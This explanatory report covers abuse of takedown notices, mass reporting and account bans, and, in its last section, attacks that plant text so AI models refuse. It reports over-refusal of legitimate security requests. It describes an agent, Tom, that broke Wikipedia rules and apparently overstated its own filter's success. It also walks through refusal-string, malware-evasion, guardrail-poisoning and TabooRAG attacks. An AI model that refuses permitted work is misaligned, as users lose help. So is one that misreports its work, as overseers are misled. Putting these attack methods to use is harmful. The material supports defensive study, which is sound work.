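TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that YouTube again judged over 6% of web-form removal requests abusive in 2025, more than ten times the rate for its other removal tools. The web-form rate was 8.6% in early 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*.

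The 6% covers only the false notices that YouTube caught and refused, so it is not the total share of false notices. Those that fooled the reviewers are counted as "removed", and nobody knows how many there are. The number can't be worked out from counter-notices either. YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of them in 2023 and rejected most of the rest, for instance because the uploader thought crediting the owner was enough. Some people with a good case will also have decided against filing one because it meant sending their address to a stranger.

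Approved senders may behave better partly because they have more to lose. YouTube chose them, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from vetting and how much from the kind of sender YouTube approves.

YouTube restricts its most powerful tool, Content ID, even more tightly. Approved copyright owners supply reference files, and software compares uploads with them. When a video matches, the owner can block it or take its advertising revenue. TorrentFreak reports that 4,454 active Content ID users made 2.5 billion claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of those claims (0.51%) and won 67% of the disputes, or about 8.7 million. They won many of these because the owner didn't answer in time, so the successful disputes aren't all proven errors.

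The low dispute rate is weak evidence that the undisputed claims were right. EFF argues that people who earn their living on YouTube have to accept Content ID to keep doing so. A single bad reference file can also affect thousands of videos. One news channel supplied public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA.

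Vetting also fails against a patient fraudster. In 2021 US prosecutors charged two men with taking millions of dollars in advertising revenue through false Content ID claims, and both later pleaded guilty.

### Hosts' incentives after Cox v. Sony

On 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold internet companies responsible for their users' infringements. Record companies had won $1 billion from Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers despite repeated infringement notices about them. The Court reversed the verdict. It held that a company is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encourages infringement or offers a service tailored to it, and that knowing some customers infringe isn't enough.

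The DMCA's safe harbor is worth less to providers if they face less liability without it. Justice Sotomayor raised this objection in a separate opinion, warning that internet providers now had little reason to follow the DMCA. If hosts reasoned the same way, they could question doubtful notices at less risk, but they could also ignore valid ones.

But Cox only carried traffic, and courts disagree about companies that store the material. Six days after the Cox ruling, a federal court in California let a photographer's claims against Twitter, now X, go ahead because the company had allegedly ignored his notices about specific pictures. Goldman (2026), in *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, thinks the California decision is wrong on nearly every point but expects other judges to look for similar ways around Cox. He also notes a June ruling for YouTube that rejected one of the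 same arguments. Music publishers dropped their own suit against X in July, largely because Cox had weakened their position, according to Complete Music Update's *As the music publishers drop their big copyright lawsuit against X* (2026).

For now, Cox probably makes it somewhat less risky to hold back on a suspicious notice, but it doesn't make it safe to stop answering notices. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) distinguishes a host with a working compliance programme from one that does nothing. In the earlier calculation, the $75 has fallen by an unknown amount, and the $5 hasn't changed.

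### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

Congress has moved in the opposite direction on intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an image and any identical copies they know of. The US consumer regulator, the FTC, began enforcing the removal rule on 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* (2026) explains that the rule extends well beyond social media, to services that primarily provide a forum for user posts.

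Copyright law had left many victims with no remedy. The person who takes a photograph usually owns the copyright, so someone whose former partner took the picture could not send a DMCA notice. Supporters of the Act pointed to Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager. When she was 14, a classmate made fake nude pictures of her, which stayed on Snapchat for most of a year until a senator's office intervened. Speed matters more here than in most copyright disputes because every extra day gives people time to save and repost an image, and the first platform cannot remove those copies.

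But the Act lacks most of the DMCA's already thin protections against false notices. A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement that the sender believes in good faith that it was published without consent. The sender doesn't have to swear to any of this under penalty of perjury. The Act provides no counter-notice, has no equivalent of 512(f), and protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith.

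If a wrongful removal costs the same invented $5, a platform facing a $53,088 penalty would do best to remove anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a violation. Even if the FTC penalised only one in a hundred failures to remove a violation, the threshold would be about 1%.

The critics include people who work with victims. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns against image-based abuse, welcomed the criminal ban in 2025 but called the removal rule highly open to misuse and likely to backfire on victims. If false or careless requests overwhelm a platform, its staff have less time for the real ones.

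A reviewer can spot the crudest false requests in seconds, such as those targeting a newspaper article or a photo of a fully clothed politician. But a reviewer can't tell from an image whether the person in it consented. Adult performers are therefore probably the third parties most at risk, because their lawful pictures look exactly like the material the Act covers. Since the platform must also remove identical copies, one false request can affect many accounts.

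So far the FTC has focused on platforms that might remove too little. IAPP counted warning letters to at least 15 companies around the deadline. The FTC also wrote to 12 services that offer to "nudify" photographs, and it opened a website for complaints. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving each request a number so victims can track it. A platform could also give that number, and a way to reply, to the person who posted the removed image, although the Act doesn't require this.

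### What a host can do

Checking the sender's identity would have stopped several of these schemes. When a sender claims to represent a well-known company, the host can ask the company at an address it already has on file. This takes minutes and doesn't depend on anything in the notice. A typed signature and a new email account prove almost nothing, as Google's 65 accounts showed. But a host can't safely demand a passport from everyone, because the DMCA doesn't require one and a host that rejects an otherwise complete notice may lose its safe harbor for that item. It makes more sense to reserve extra checks for notices with warning signs, such as a sender who claims to represent a famous brand from a new account or who suddenly targets dozens of competing shops. For intimate images, any check has to fit within the 48-hour limit, and asking for identity documents could deter the people the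 rule exists to protect, such as a frightened teenager.

Hosts should give frequent senders faster treatment only if their past notices have been reliable. YouTube's figures support limiting access to powerful tools, provided the host keeps auditing the people who have access. Sending many notices doesn't make a sender reliable. Enforcity sent hundreds of reports, and Automattic could use none of them. A host can track what share of each sender's notices it rejects or reverses, and move senders with poor records to slower manual review. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires platforms to suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices.

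Hiding material is nearly always better than deleting it. The DMCA lets a host disable access, so the host can keep the file, its address and its comments in storage until the dispute ends. A threat like Brady's would also lose much of its force if strikes took effect only after the uploader had a fair chance to object. YouTube already allows a similar delay at one stage of Content ID disputes. An owner can schedule a removal seven days ahead, and the uploader can avoid a strike by withdrawing the appeal or deleting the video in that time. This helps uploaders who are in the wrong more than those who are in the right, because they have to give in to avoid the strike. It would be better to withhold the strike while a counter-notice is pending.

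Before an uploader submits a counter-notice, the host should explain in plain language that the sender of the takedown notice will see the uploader's address. The host can also reread the original notice then, since the uploader's willingness to sign under penalty of perjury is new information. If the notice is an obvious fake, the host can treat it as invalid and restore the material immediately. The wait of 10 to 14 business days applies to genuine disputes, in which both people claim to be right.

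Publishing notices lets outsiders find patterns that no single recipient can see. Google sends copies of notices to Lumen, a public archive that removes contact details but often leaves the sender's name. Tewari could not have traced backdated articles across thousands of notices without this archive. Uploaders can also use a public record to find others who have had trouble with the same sender. For intimate images, a host should publish at most the number of notices, because publishing an image's address would lead people to it.

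Barring abusers costs little, and YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to misuse its copyright tools. Determined senders come back under new names, so a host should look for links between accounts, as Google did, before closing them one at a time. Lawsuits cost far more. YouTube described its spending on the Brady investigation as substantial, and it recovered $25,000, which it promised to a charity. But a large host can pay for investigators and lawyers and a Minecraft player can't, so if the host never sues, enforcing 512(f) is left to the people least able to do it.

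## Handling mass reports and automated account bans

Reporting abuse on a social network usually takes only an account and a few taps, whereas a copyright notice needs a name, a signature and a statement about ownership. One false report rarely achieves much, so attackers send many. In mass reporting, a group of people, or one person with many accounts, reports the same target, hoping the platform will wrongly remove a post or ban its author.

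### How reports turn into a ban

A large platform gets more reports than its staff can read, so it must choose which to review first. In March 2020 Facebook warned that it was short of moderators and would rely more on AI to sort reports, and that no person would ever see some of them. Three years later it still wasn't fully reviewing everything that users flagged, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). A platform could sort reports by how serious the alleged offence is, by the post's audience or by the number of people complaining. Sorting by number lets an organised group push its target to the front of the queue, though it is reasonable in ordinary times, since a post that upsets a hundred people probably deserves attention before one that upsets one.

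An operator could also skip the queue and act once reports reach a set number, for example by hiding a post until someone has checked it. People who sell bans imply that Instagram works this way. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, instead describes a threshold for strikes, which are penalties it records after finding a violation. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, explains how strikes add up.

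When someone reports an account, Meta looks at its name, profile picture, strike history and a few recent posts. A first strike usually brings only a warning. Later strikes can take away features such as live video, and Meta disables an account that reaches a set number of ordinary strikes or a separate number of severe ones. Strikes expire after a year. For most violations, Meta doesn't give a strike for a post more than 90 days old, which keeps attackers from using a person's entire posting history against them. Facebook also suspends accounts for increasingly long periods before disabling them, but Instagram doesn't.

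Mass reporting can work under this system even if nobody counts the reports. Suppose a group falsely reports 60 of someone's recent posts, and reviewers wrongly uphold 1% of such reports. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one strike is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. Choosing posts that nearly break the rules raises the error rate, and at 5% the group can expect three strikes on average. The investigative newsroom ProPublica found that ban sellers often pick people whose pictures verge on nudity, which Instagram prohibits.

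Meta can disable an account after a single post of content it considers egregious, such as child sexual exploitation. Strike counts offer no protection in these cases, so an attacker has good reason to allege this kind of violation.

An appeal should catch many of these mistakes if it doesn't just repeat the first judgement. Suppose a first reviewer wrongly bans 5% of falsely reported accounts. If an independent second reviewer errs equally often, only 0.25% stay banned. If the same model handles both stages and sees the same evidence, the figure could stay close to 5%.

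Users and Meta disagree about who hears appeals. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its case, and many said that decisions seemed automatic even on appeal. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta planned to let AI handle appeals, but Meta's announcement was less sweeping. Meta (2026) wrote that people would keep "a key role" in its most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. That could mean a person reads every appeal, or only that staff check a sample.

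Some users also believe that frequent reports make a platform show their posts to fewer people, which they call shadow-banning. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* mentions a marketing professional who said a Facebook representative had confirmed this, and a user whose posts disappeared from Instagram's "explore" tab after someone reported her. This evidence is thin, but if platforms do this, it would help attackers, because people seldom appeal a penalty they haven't noticed.

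| Step | Confirmed by the platform | Alleged or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Facebook has used AI to sort reports, some of which no person sees | More reports bring a faster review |
| Threshold | Meta disables accounts at a set number of strikes | A set number of reports triggers a takedown |
| Reduced reach | Meta can stop recommending accounts that collect strikes | Reports alone reduce an account's reach |
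| Appeals | Meta says people keep a key role | Software alone rejects appeals |

### Evidence that people do this on purpose

Meta has disclosed organised abuse of its reporting tools. In late 2021 it said it had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes how members sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against a target. Many also ran fake accounts in their targets' names and then reported the real accounts as fake. But they sent the complaints mostly from real and duplicate accounts, so removing accounts of invented people would not have stopped them. A few months later Meta (2022) described a network in Russia that had reported people there and in Ukraine for fictitious violations. These disclosures establish that groups tried to silence people this way, but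 it is harder to tell how often they succeeded.

Paid banning gives better evidence of success. ProPublica investigated a seller known as OBN, who wrote that he had made about $300,000 from banning accounts and getting them back. More than half a dozen people, with a combined following of over 45 million, said they had lost accounts shortly after he threatened them. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that OBN had some short-term success in abusing its systems, but said that he more often took people's money by pretending he could ban and restore accounts. OBN also broke into some accounts and posted offensive material on them, so false reports don't explain all the bans.

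Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found bans on sale for as little as $60, though OBN charged far more for prominent targets. OBN told Tiara Johnson, a former adult performer with 2.8 million followers, that someone had paid him $3,000 to get her banned. She paid him the same amount to restore her account, but he did not restore it.

At that price, a ban can cost the victim many times what the buyer pays. Kristian Murphy, a music manager, earned $15,000 to $20,000 a month from his Instagram account before it went down hours after a threat from OBN. One month offline would have cost him five to seven times the $3,000 price of a ban. Danii Banks, a model, estimated her losses at $300,000, or 100 times that price. These are the victims' own estimates, and nobody has published what the buyers paid in their cases. The seller also profits from a slow recovery, because a desperate owner may pay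 to speed it up.

Idriss Qibaa seems to have turned account bans into a subscription business. He said on a podcast in January 2024 that more than 200 people paid him every month to keep their accounts, and that he made over $600,000 a month, or roughly $3,000 from each. Meta later sued him, alleging that he filed false reports and that Instagram disabled the accounts the same day, sometimes restoring them that day too, according to Court Watch's *Meta Sues Alleged Violent Extortionist For Holding Instagram Accounts Hostage*. The income figure is Qibaa's own boast and the false reports are an allegation, but Meta had little reason to exaggerate how easily someone fooled its systems.

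Restoration time can depend heavily on who the victim is. Instagram locks an account and marks it as a memorial if it accepts a report that the owner has died. In 2021, someone who sold account bans used such a report to lock the account of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Instagram restored it within about an hour, but the seller told Motherboard that ordinary users could wait days or perhaps weeks.

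### Wrongful bans without an attacker

Discord, a chat platform, compares uploaded images with known harmful material. Innocent pictures sometimes match, so Discord is supposed to pause the user's uploads until staff have checked the image. In 2026 a bug banned the users instead and kept the bans from ending automatically. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes Discord's count of about 8,200 accounts since May, plus 200 more in one weekend, when pictures of chessboards and Minecraft inventories triggered matches. GMX quotes Discord's technology chief as saying about 8,000, plus the same 200. Discord says it has lifted all the bans, but a community note on its post disputes that.

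Discord knew that its detector produced false matches and had planned a mild response to them, a short wait. Because of the bug, users lost their accounts instead. An operator that tests only its detector's error rate would miss this kind of failure.

In one of several prominent mistakes that autumn, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes on 17 October 2026, in the middle of a national day of action. Administrators couldn't get in for several hours after that. Wallace (2026) recounts in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that a Meta executive first blamed unusually heavy activity. The next day he said that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down in response.

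In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts before the October election. Meta denied favouring his opponent and blamed technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which weakens that explanation. Meta also told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on either campaign's advertising account within two hours. So Meta can restore accounts quickly, at least when only a few are involved and a court is threatening daily fines.

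Less prominent users have waited much longer. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram from Portugal, with nearly a million followers. Constantin writes that Meta accused them of fraud in March 2026 and rejected their appeal a week later. After hackers seized her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. Her ban wasn't purely accidental, but nothing suggests that the hackers wanted it. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

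Nobody is known to have triggered any of these responses to harm the people affected, but they show how much harm someone could do by triggering one deliberately.

### What 13% fewer mistakes would mean

Language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026, and Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting that Wallace cites. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that the change could save billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that money is the reason.

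Meta says that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more real violations. But its employees told the Guardian on 25 November 2026 that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and that people whose posts Meta wrongly removes find it harder to get help (summarised in Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The Guardian also described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

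Both sides could be right. A 13% reduction leaves 87 mistakes for every 100 that people would have made, so if cheaper reviews lead Meta to make 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes stays about the same. Results can also improve on average while getting worse in a less common language. The employees are partly complaining about account recovery, which a test of first decisions doesn't measure. Meta's spokesman said that older tools had made all five bans the New York Times asked about, so some of the anger may concern systems that Meta is replacing.

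The comparison is also a poor guide to attacks, for the same reason that an ordinary false positive rate is. Human reviewers' mistakes are more varied than a single model's, which probably makes them harder to exploit on a large scale.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. For 200 billion pieces, that could still mean up to 200 million wrongful removals. Most of the content was never in danger of removal, and including it makes the error rate look small. The share of bans that Meta reverses on appeal would be more useful to a reviewer. The Oversight Board has asked platforms for detailed reports on the accounts they disable.

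### Giving some reporters less weight

A platform that acts on the number of reports can make that number harder to fake by weighting each report according to the reporter's past accuracy.

Suppose a platform automatically hides an account when its report score reaches 50, and every report adds 1. A group of 60 coordinated accounts, each reporting the target once, scores 60 and gets it hidden. If a report instead adds only 0.05 until reviewers have upheld a report from the same sender, and none of the 60 has an upheld report, the group scores 60 × 0.05 = 3. It would need 1,000 such accounts to reach 50.

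The same rule hurts honest newcomers. A woman might join the platform because a former partner is posting threats against her there. Her report is true, but it counts as only 0.05 of a report. Under the old rule, she and 49 friends could have reached the threshold together, but now she needs 999 supporters if their accounts are as new as hers.

Something similar happened to the journalist in the Oversight Board's case. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures with a bullseye over her face. Meta recognised the threats only after she complained to employees she knew, which most people can't do.

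The platform should therefore use weights only to decide whether to act automatically, never to decide whether someone reads the report. A single report of a serious threat should reach a reviewer even if it comes from an account made that morning. Attackers will learn to allege serious threats, so this will take staff time. Grouping reports limits the work, because 60 complaints about one post then need only one review.

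Patient attackers can raise their accounts' weight by accurately reporting obvious spam. If each upheld report adds 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, an account reaches full weight after 19 such reports. Fifty of these accounts can then pass the threshold together, and software could file the 950 reports needed to prepare them. An operator can give less credit for easy reports, cut a reporter's weight sharply after a false report, and treat accounts that keep reporting the same targets as a single reporter. But a victim's friends may also report the same posts, so when reports are grouped this way, the operator should send the case to a human reviewer instead of dismissing it.

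### Checking that a reported message is real

Reviewers can read public posts. Private messages are harder to check because services such as WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read it. If someone reports a threat, the platform has no copy to compare it with, and anybody can fake a screenshot.

Message franking lets the platform check the report without reading anyone's other messages. Facebook introduced the method, and Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, set out how it works:

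1. The sender's app makes a commitment to the message, which works like a sealed envelope. From the message *m* it computes a short string *c* and a secret key *k*. Nobody can learn *m* from *c* alone, and nobody can find a second message that also fits *c*. The app sends *c* alongside the encrypted message and passes *k* to the recipient under the encryption. The recipient's app rejects the message if *c*, *k* and *m* don't match.
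2. The platform adds a server tag. It can't read *m*, but it sees *c* and knows who sent it. With a key that only the platform holds, it computes a tag *t* over *c* and the sender's identity, and delivers *t* with the message.
3. To report the message, the recipient sends the platform *m*, *k*, *c* and *t*. The platform verifies that *t* is its own tag for *c* and that sender, and then that *k* opens *c* to reveal *m*.

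A reporter who invents a message fails at the last step, because the invented text won't match the original *c* and a new *c* has no valid tag. The recipient's check in step 1 protects against the opposite abuse, in which a sender makes an abusive message that the recipient can read but can't report. A flaw in Facebook's first design allowed this.

Ordinary franking verifies each message separately, so a reporter can still mislead by leaving messages out. In an example from Namavari and Ristenpart, Alice sends Bob two messages, the second about a loss she has suffered, and Bob then answers the first. If Alice reports the conversation without her first message, Bob seems to be mocking her loss. Timestamps don't show which message Bob was answering, because he may have sent his reply before her second message reached him.

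Their alternative, transcript franking, lets a user report any part of a conversation while showing the moderator the order of the messages and where any are missing. The platform counts the messages each person has sent and received. It issues one tag when someone sends a message and another when the recipient's app accepts it, and both tags include the current counts. Suppose Alice reports two of Bob's messages. Her counts were 5 sent and 8 received when the first arrived, and 7 sent and 12 received when the second arrived. A moderator can tell that, between the two reported messages, Alice sent two messages and Bob sent three that the report omits.

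The receipt tag also lets Alice include her own messages in a report. Under earlier schemes, a reporter could prove only what she had received, since she might have sent Bob something his app couldn't open. Now Bob's app confirms that it accepted her message, and he can't block a later report by going offline. The platform records the order of messages, whereas an earlier proposal relied on each user's app, and Bob's app could misreport what he had seen. This takes a small amount of storage for every conversation, with two counters per member in a group chat, although the paper also describes a way to keep this data on users' devices.

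A gap in the transcript shows that messages are missing, but not what they contained. Someone who provokes Bob for an hour and reports only his angry reply will leave a visible gap, and a careful moderator can ask Bob to fill it. But if the provocation happened in a phone call or at school, the transcript will look complete. Franking also can't show who was holding Bob's phone or whether a genuine message broke a rule, so sixty people in a group chat can still report a real and harmless joke. Because the platform holds the tagging key, a valid tag proves little to an outsider who doesn't trust the platform.

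### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the target of a false report several rights, including the right to an explanation if a host restricts their content or account. The explanation must include the facts the host relied on, whether it acted on a notice and whether it used automated tools. This applies to reduced visibility as well as removal, so shadow-banning users without telling them is generally unlawful.

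All but small platforms must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They may not decide these complaints by software alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. If Meta lets AI reject appeals without human involvement, as many users suspect, it is breaking this rule in Europe.

A user who loses an appeal to the platform can go to an independent dispute settlement body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. Meta told the Hansons, "You cannot request another review of this decision." In the EU, that can be true only of Meta's own process. Meta also warned them that it would permanently delete their information, which would leave an outside body with little to restore. Platforms should keep a banned account's data at least until the time for complaints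 has run out, so that a successful appeal can still restore the account. Ninety days is also a long time for a business to wait. Someone with Murphy's income would lose $45,000 to $60,000 in that time.

The Act requires platforms to stop handling notices from people who frequently send unfounded ones, but only after a warning and for a reasonable time. Platforms must assess each case individually, considering factors including the number of unfounded notices, their share of the total and, where possible, the sender's intentions.

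That rule suits a single prolific abuser, such as a ban seller, if he keeps using the same account. It does little against 60 people who each file one false report, because none of them does so frequently. It also applies only to notices about illegal content, while many mass reports allege just a breach of the platform's own rules. Meta's policy against mass reporting is better suited to these cases because it applies to people who work together to get an account wrongly removed, however few reports each of them sends.

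## Keeping planted text from making an AI model refuse

An attacker may only need to write something on a web page that an AI model later reads to make the model refuse a stranger's request, whereas getting an account banned requires sending the platform a report.

This works because a model rarely receives a user's question alone. The surrounding software sends it the question together with the operator's instructions, earlier messages and any documents the software has fetched, all as one long text called the context. The model reads the whole context before deciding whether to answer, and a guardrail often does the same. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists places where outsiders can add text, including support tickets, wiki pages, program logs and group chats. A robot that acts on speech has a similar weakness, because a passer-by can shout a warning.

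### How wording affects refusals

The 2,390 requests in *Defensive Refusal Bias* came from an American competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and none of those about reading logs.

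Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed the statement of permission and asked for help with the same tasks, the rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence about wording than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same, whereas a request that mentions a payload may also ask for something riskier than one that doesn't. Models refused 50% of requests with both alarming words and a claim of permission, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

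The researchers counted evasive or very general advice as a refusal, and the three models they tested date from 2024. Newer models also refuse harmless requests. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported complaints that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did this. Anthropic had warned that its guardrails would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If each session had a 5% chance of being blocked, an agent whose job took ten sessions would be blocked at least once about 40% of the time.

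Deleting suspicious words from documents is unlikely to solve the problem, because a document can resemble dangerous material without containing any particular word. In the study, a predictor of the models' refusals that used the overall meaning of a request ranked a refused request above an answered one 83% of the time. A predictor that used only alarming words and claims of permission did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

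The students wrote their own requests, so the study is only indirect evidence about text that somebody else plants. It does show why agents are especially exposed, because a student can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may stop or report that it has finished the job.

### The test string and the agent called Tom

By September 2025, Anthropic had published a string of characters that always made its Claude models refuse. According to Anthropic's documentation, starting with Claude 4, a classifier checks each reply as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. The developer's software then receives a "refusal" code but no message to show the user. The string let developers test how their software handled this without writing a dangerous request.

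The documentation also told developers to remove or change the refused part of a conversation before continuing, because Claude would otherwise keep refusing. But the string was public, and it worked for anyone who could get Claude to read it.

In February 2026 people were putting the string on their websites. *of agents and refusals* (cerement, 2026), a post dated 13 February, mentions that the string had circulated a couple of days earlier. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of his site, hoping to reduce AI-generated spam. When he asked Claude about one of those pages, the chat stopped. He noticed that Claude often read a stored copy of a page, shared with other users, so he expected the string to take a few days to have its full effect. Removing a planted string would presumably take as long to work.

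Tom, an AI agent built on Claude, encountered the string in March. It had been editing Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist and had created several articles, although Wikipedia prohibits using AI to write articles from scratch. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an outside account of the dispute, reports that volunteers flagged the writing on 6 March and that Tom then disclosed that it was an AI agent. An editor posted the string on Tom's talk page, where users leave each other messages, and Tom stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account.

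Tom's operator didn't know why Tom had stopped. *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the blog Tom writes as clawtom, describes twelve hours of debugging. A scheduled program kept fetching the talk page, and each time Claude read the string, the session ended without an error message, which looked like a timeout or a bug. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that Tom itself had done something wrong, so the operator first took away its Wikipedia task.

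That didn't help, probably because the string was already in the saved history from earlier runs. Frichette explains that software that replays a stored conversation sends the string back to the model every time, so a single planted entry can block all later requests. The operator eventually cleared the history and changed the code to replace the string before it reached Claude.

About a week after the first attempt, an editor posted the string again, and Tom kept replying. The Wikipedian reports that an editor checked the public code history and found that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts. *The Interrogation* (clawtom, 2026) mentions both attempts but says only that the string had no effect. That fits the second attempt but contradicts Tom's own account of the first. The twelve-hour figure also comes from Tom's blog. If it is right, and posting the string took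 a minute, the operator lost 720 times as much time as the editor spent.

The editors had a reasonable complaint, since Tom was breaking Wikipedia's rules, but blocking the account was enough to stop its edits to articles. The string ended entire sessions, including any work unrelated to Wikipedia, and it would have done the same to any other Claude agent that read the page.

Tom also wrote a filter for NanoClaw, the software it runs on, and offered it to other users. In the discussion of that proposal, *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (clawtom, 2026), a reviewer found that the first version removed the string but returned the cleaned text under the wrong field name, so Claude would still have received the original. Tom had written that the filter caught the string in a live attack, but the operator's separate change is a likelier explanation. Putting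 a harmless marker on a page and checking whether it reached the model would have revealed the mistake.

Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had changed Claude so that the string no longer worked. However, ordinary text that looks dangerous can still cause refusals.

### When software mistakes a refusal for an all-clear

*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, June 2026) describes spyware that begins with text on forbidden subjects. The text does nothing when the program runs, but an AI scanner that reads it may refuse to examine the rest of the file.

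JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains how planted text can let malware through. The model may be able to recognise the malicious code, but the guardrail cuts off its answer. If the scanner treats "no answer" as "nothing found", the file passes and harms the people who install it. The trick only works on systems that rely too heavily on a language model, and Schneier's post notes that ordinary malware detection still catches such files.

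Other automated checks can fail in the same way. Olejnik warns in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that when a refusal stops an AI auditor before it has collected any evidence, the record can look like a normal completion. Zhou and colleagues planted text that made guardrails produce 13 to 63 times as much text as usual, and some systems let an action through when the check exceeded its limit.

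### Attacks that need access to the user's software

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang and colleagues studied four kinds of attacker. Two insert text into a user's requests. One of these can examine the guardrail's internals, while the other can only send it requests and see its responses. The other two attackers tamper with the model's fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. One makes the model refuse requests in general, and the other makes it refuse only requests that contain a hidden trigger, which the attacker must also insert.

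For the first two, suppose *u* is a harmless question and *t* is the template that the user's software adds to it. The guardrail *f* returns 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. The attacker looks for an altered template *t′* such that

f(u + t) = 0 but f(u + t′) = 1

for as many different questions as possible. The search starts with an openly harmful request and keeps changing or deleting parts of it. It favours versions that are short, no longer look harmful and still cause refusals. The researchers then tried the result on questions they hadn't used in the search, including programming, mathematics and reading tasks.

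Text of about 30 characters, found using access to the guardrail's internals, blocked over 97% of requests on Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model that anyone can download. In fine-tuning experiments, 20 harmful training examples were enough to make a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of requests.

These attackers need a lot of access. To change a template, they have to break into the user's software or trick the user into installing a malicious template. Someone who can do that could usually shut the program down instead, although refusals are less conspicuous. Fine-tuning requires access to the training process or its data. The 97% therefore shows how badly a guardrail can fail after a break-in, but it is little evidence of what a stranger could do by posting on a forum.

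### One planted document for each question

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TabooRAG, an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems whose document collections outsiders can add to. The attacker adds one document for each question and never has to contact the target system.

The planted document makes the subject of the question seem restricted, for example by describing an invented court order against identifying the person the user is asking about. It doesn't tell the model to refuse. The attacker first tests drafts on a stand-in system. An AI model revises each draft until it ranks near the top of the search results and the stand-in refuses to answer.

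Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each of three public collections: Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA. They tried the attack on nine models, giving each model five documents per question. They left out questions that a model couldn't answer even without an attack, and averaged the results of five runs. A small model that looks for planted instructions screened new documents before they entered the collection.

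After this screening, TabooRAG blocked 62.1% of questions on average, with results ranging from 45% to 81%. The best earlier method for each combination of model and question set averaged 37.1%.

The best earlier methods were adapted from attacks designed to produce wrong answers, and one of them needed five documents per question. Attacks designed to cause refusals did much worse. In 2024, Shafran and colleagues added meaningless text to documents and adjusted it by repeatedly querying the target system. When Li and colleagues repeated this attack on Natural Questions, it blocked 64% of questions on Llama 3, an older and smaller model, but only 22% on GPT-5.2. With screening, both figures fell to about 5%. The 2025 attack by Suo and colleagues, which plants openly dangerous instructions, blocked 75% of questions on Llama 3 but only 6% on GPT-5.2, even without screening.

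TabooRAG is also cheap. It used about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per question, which would cost roughly nine cents at $5 per million tokens.

### Why the same document works on different models

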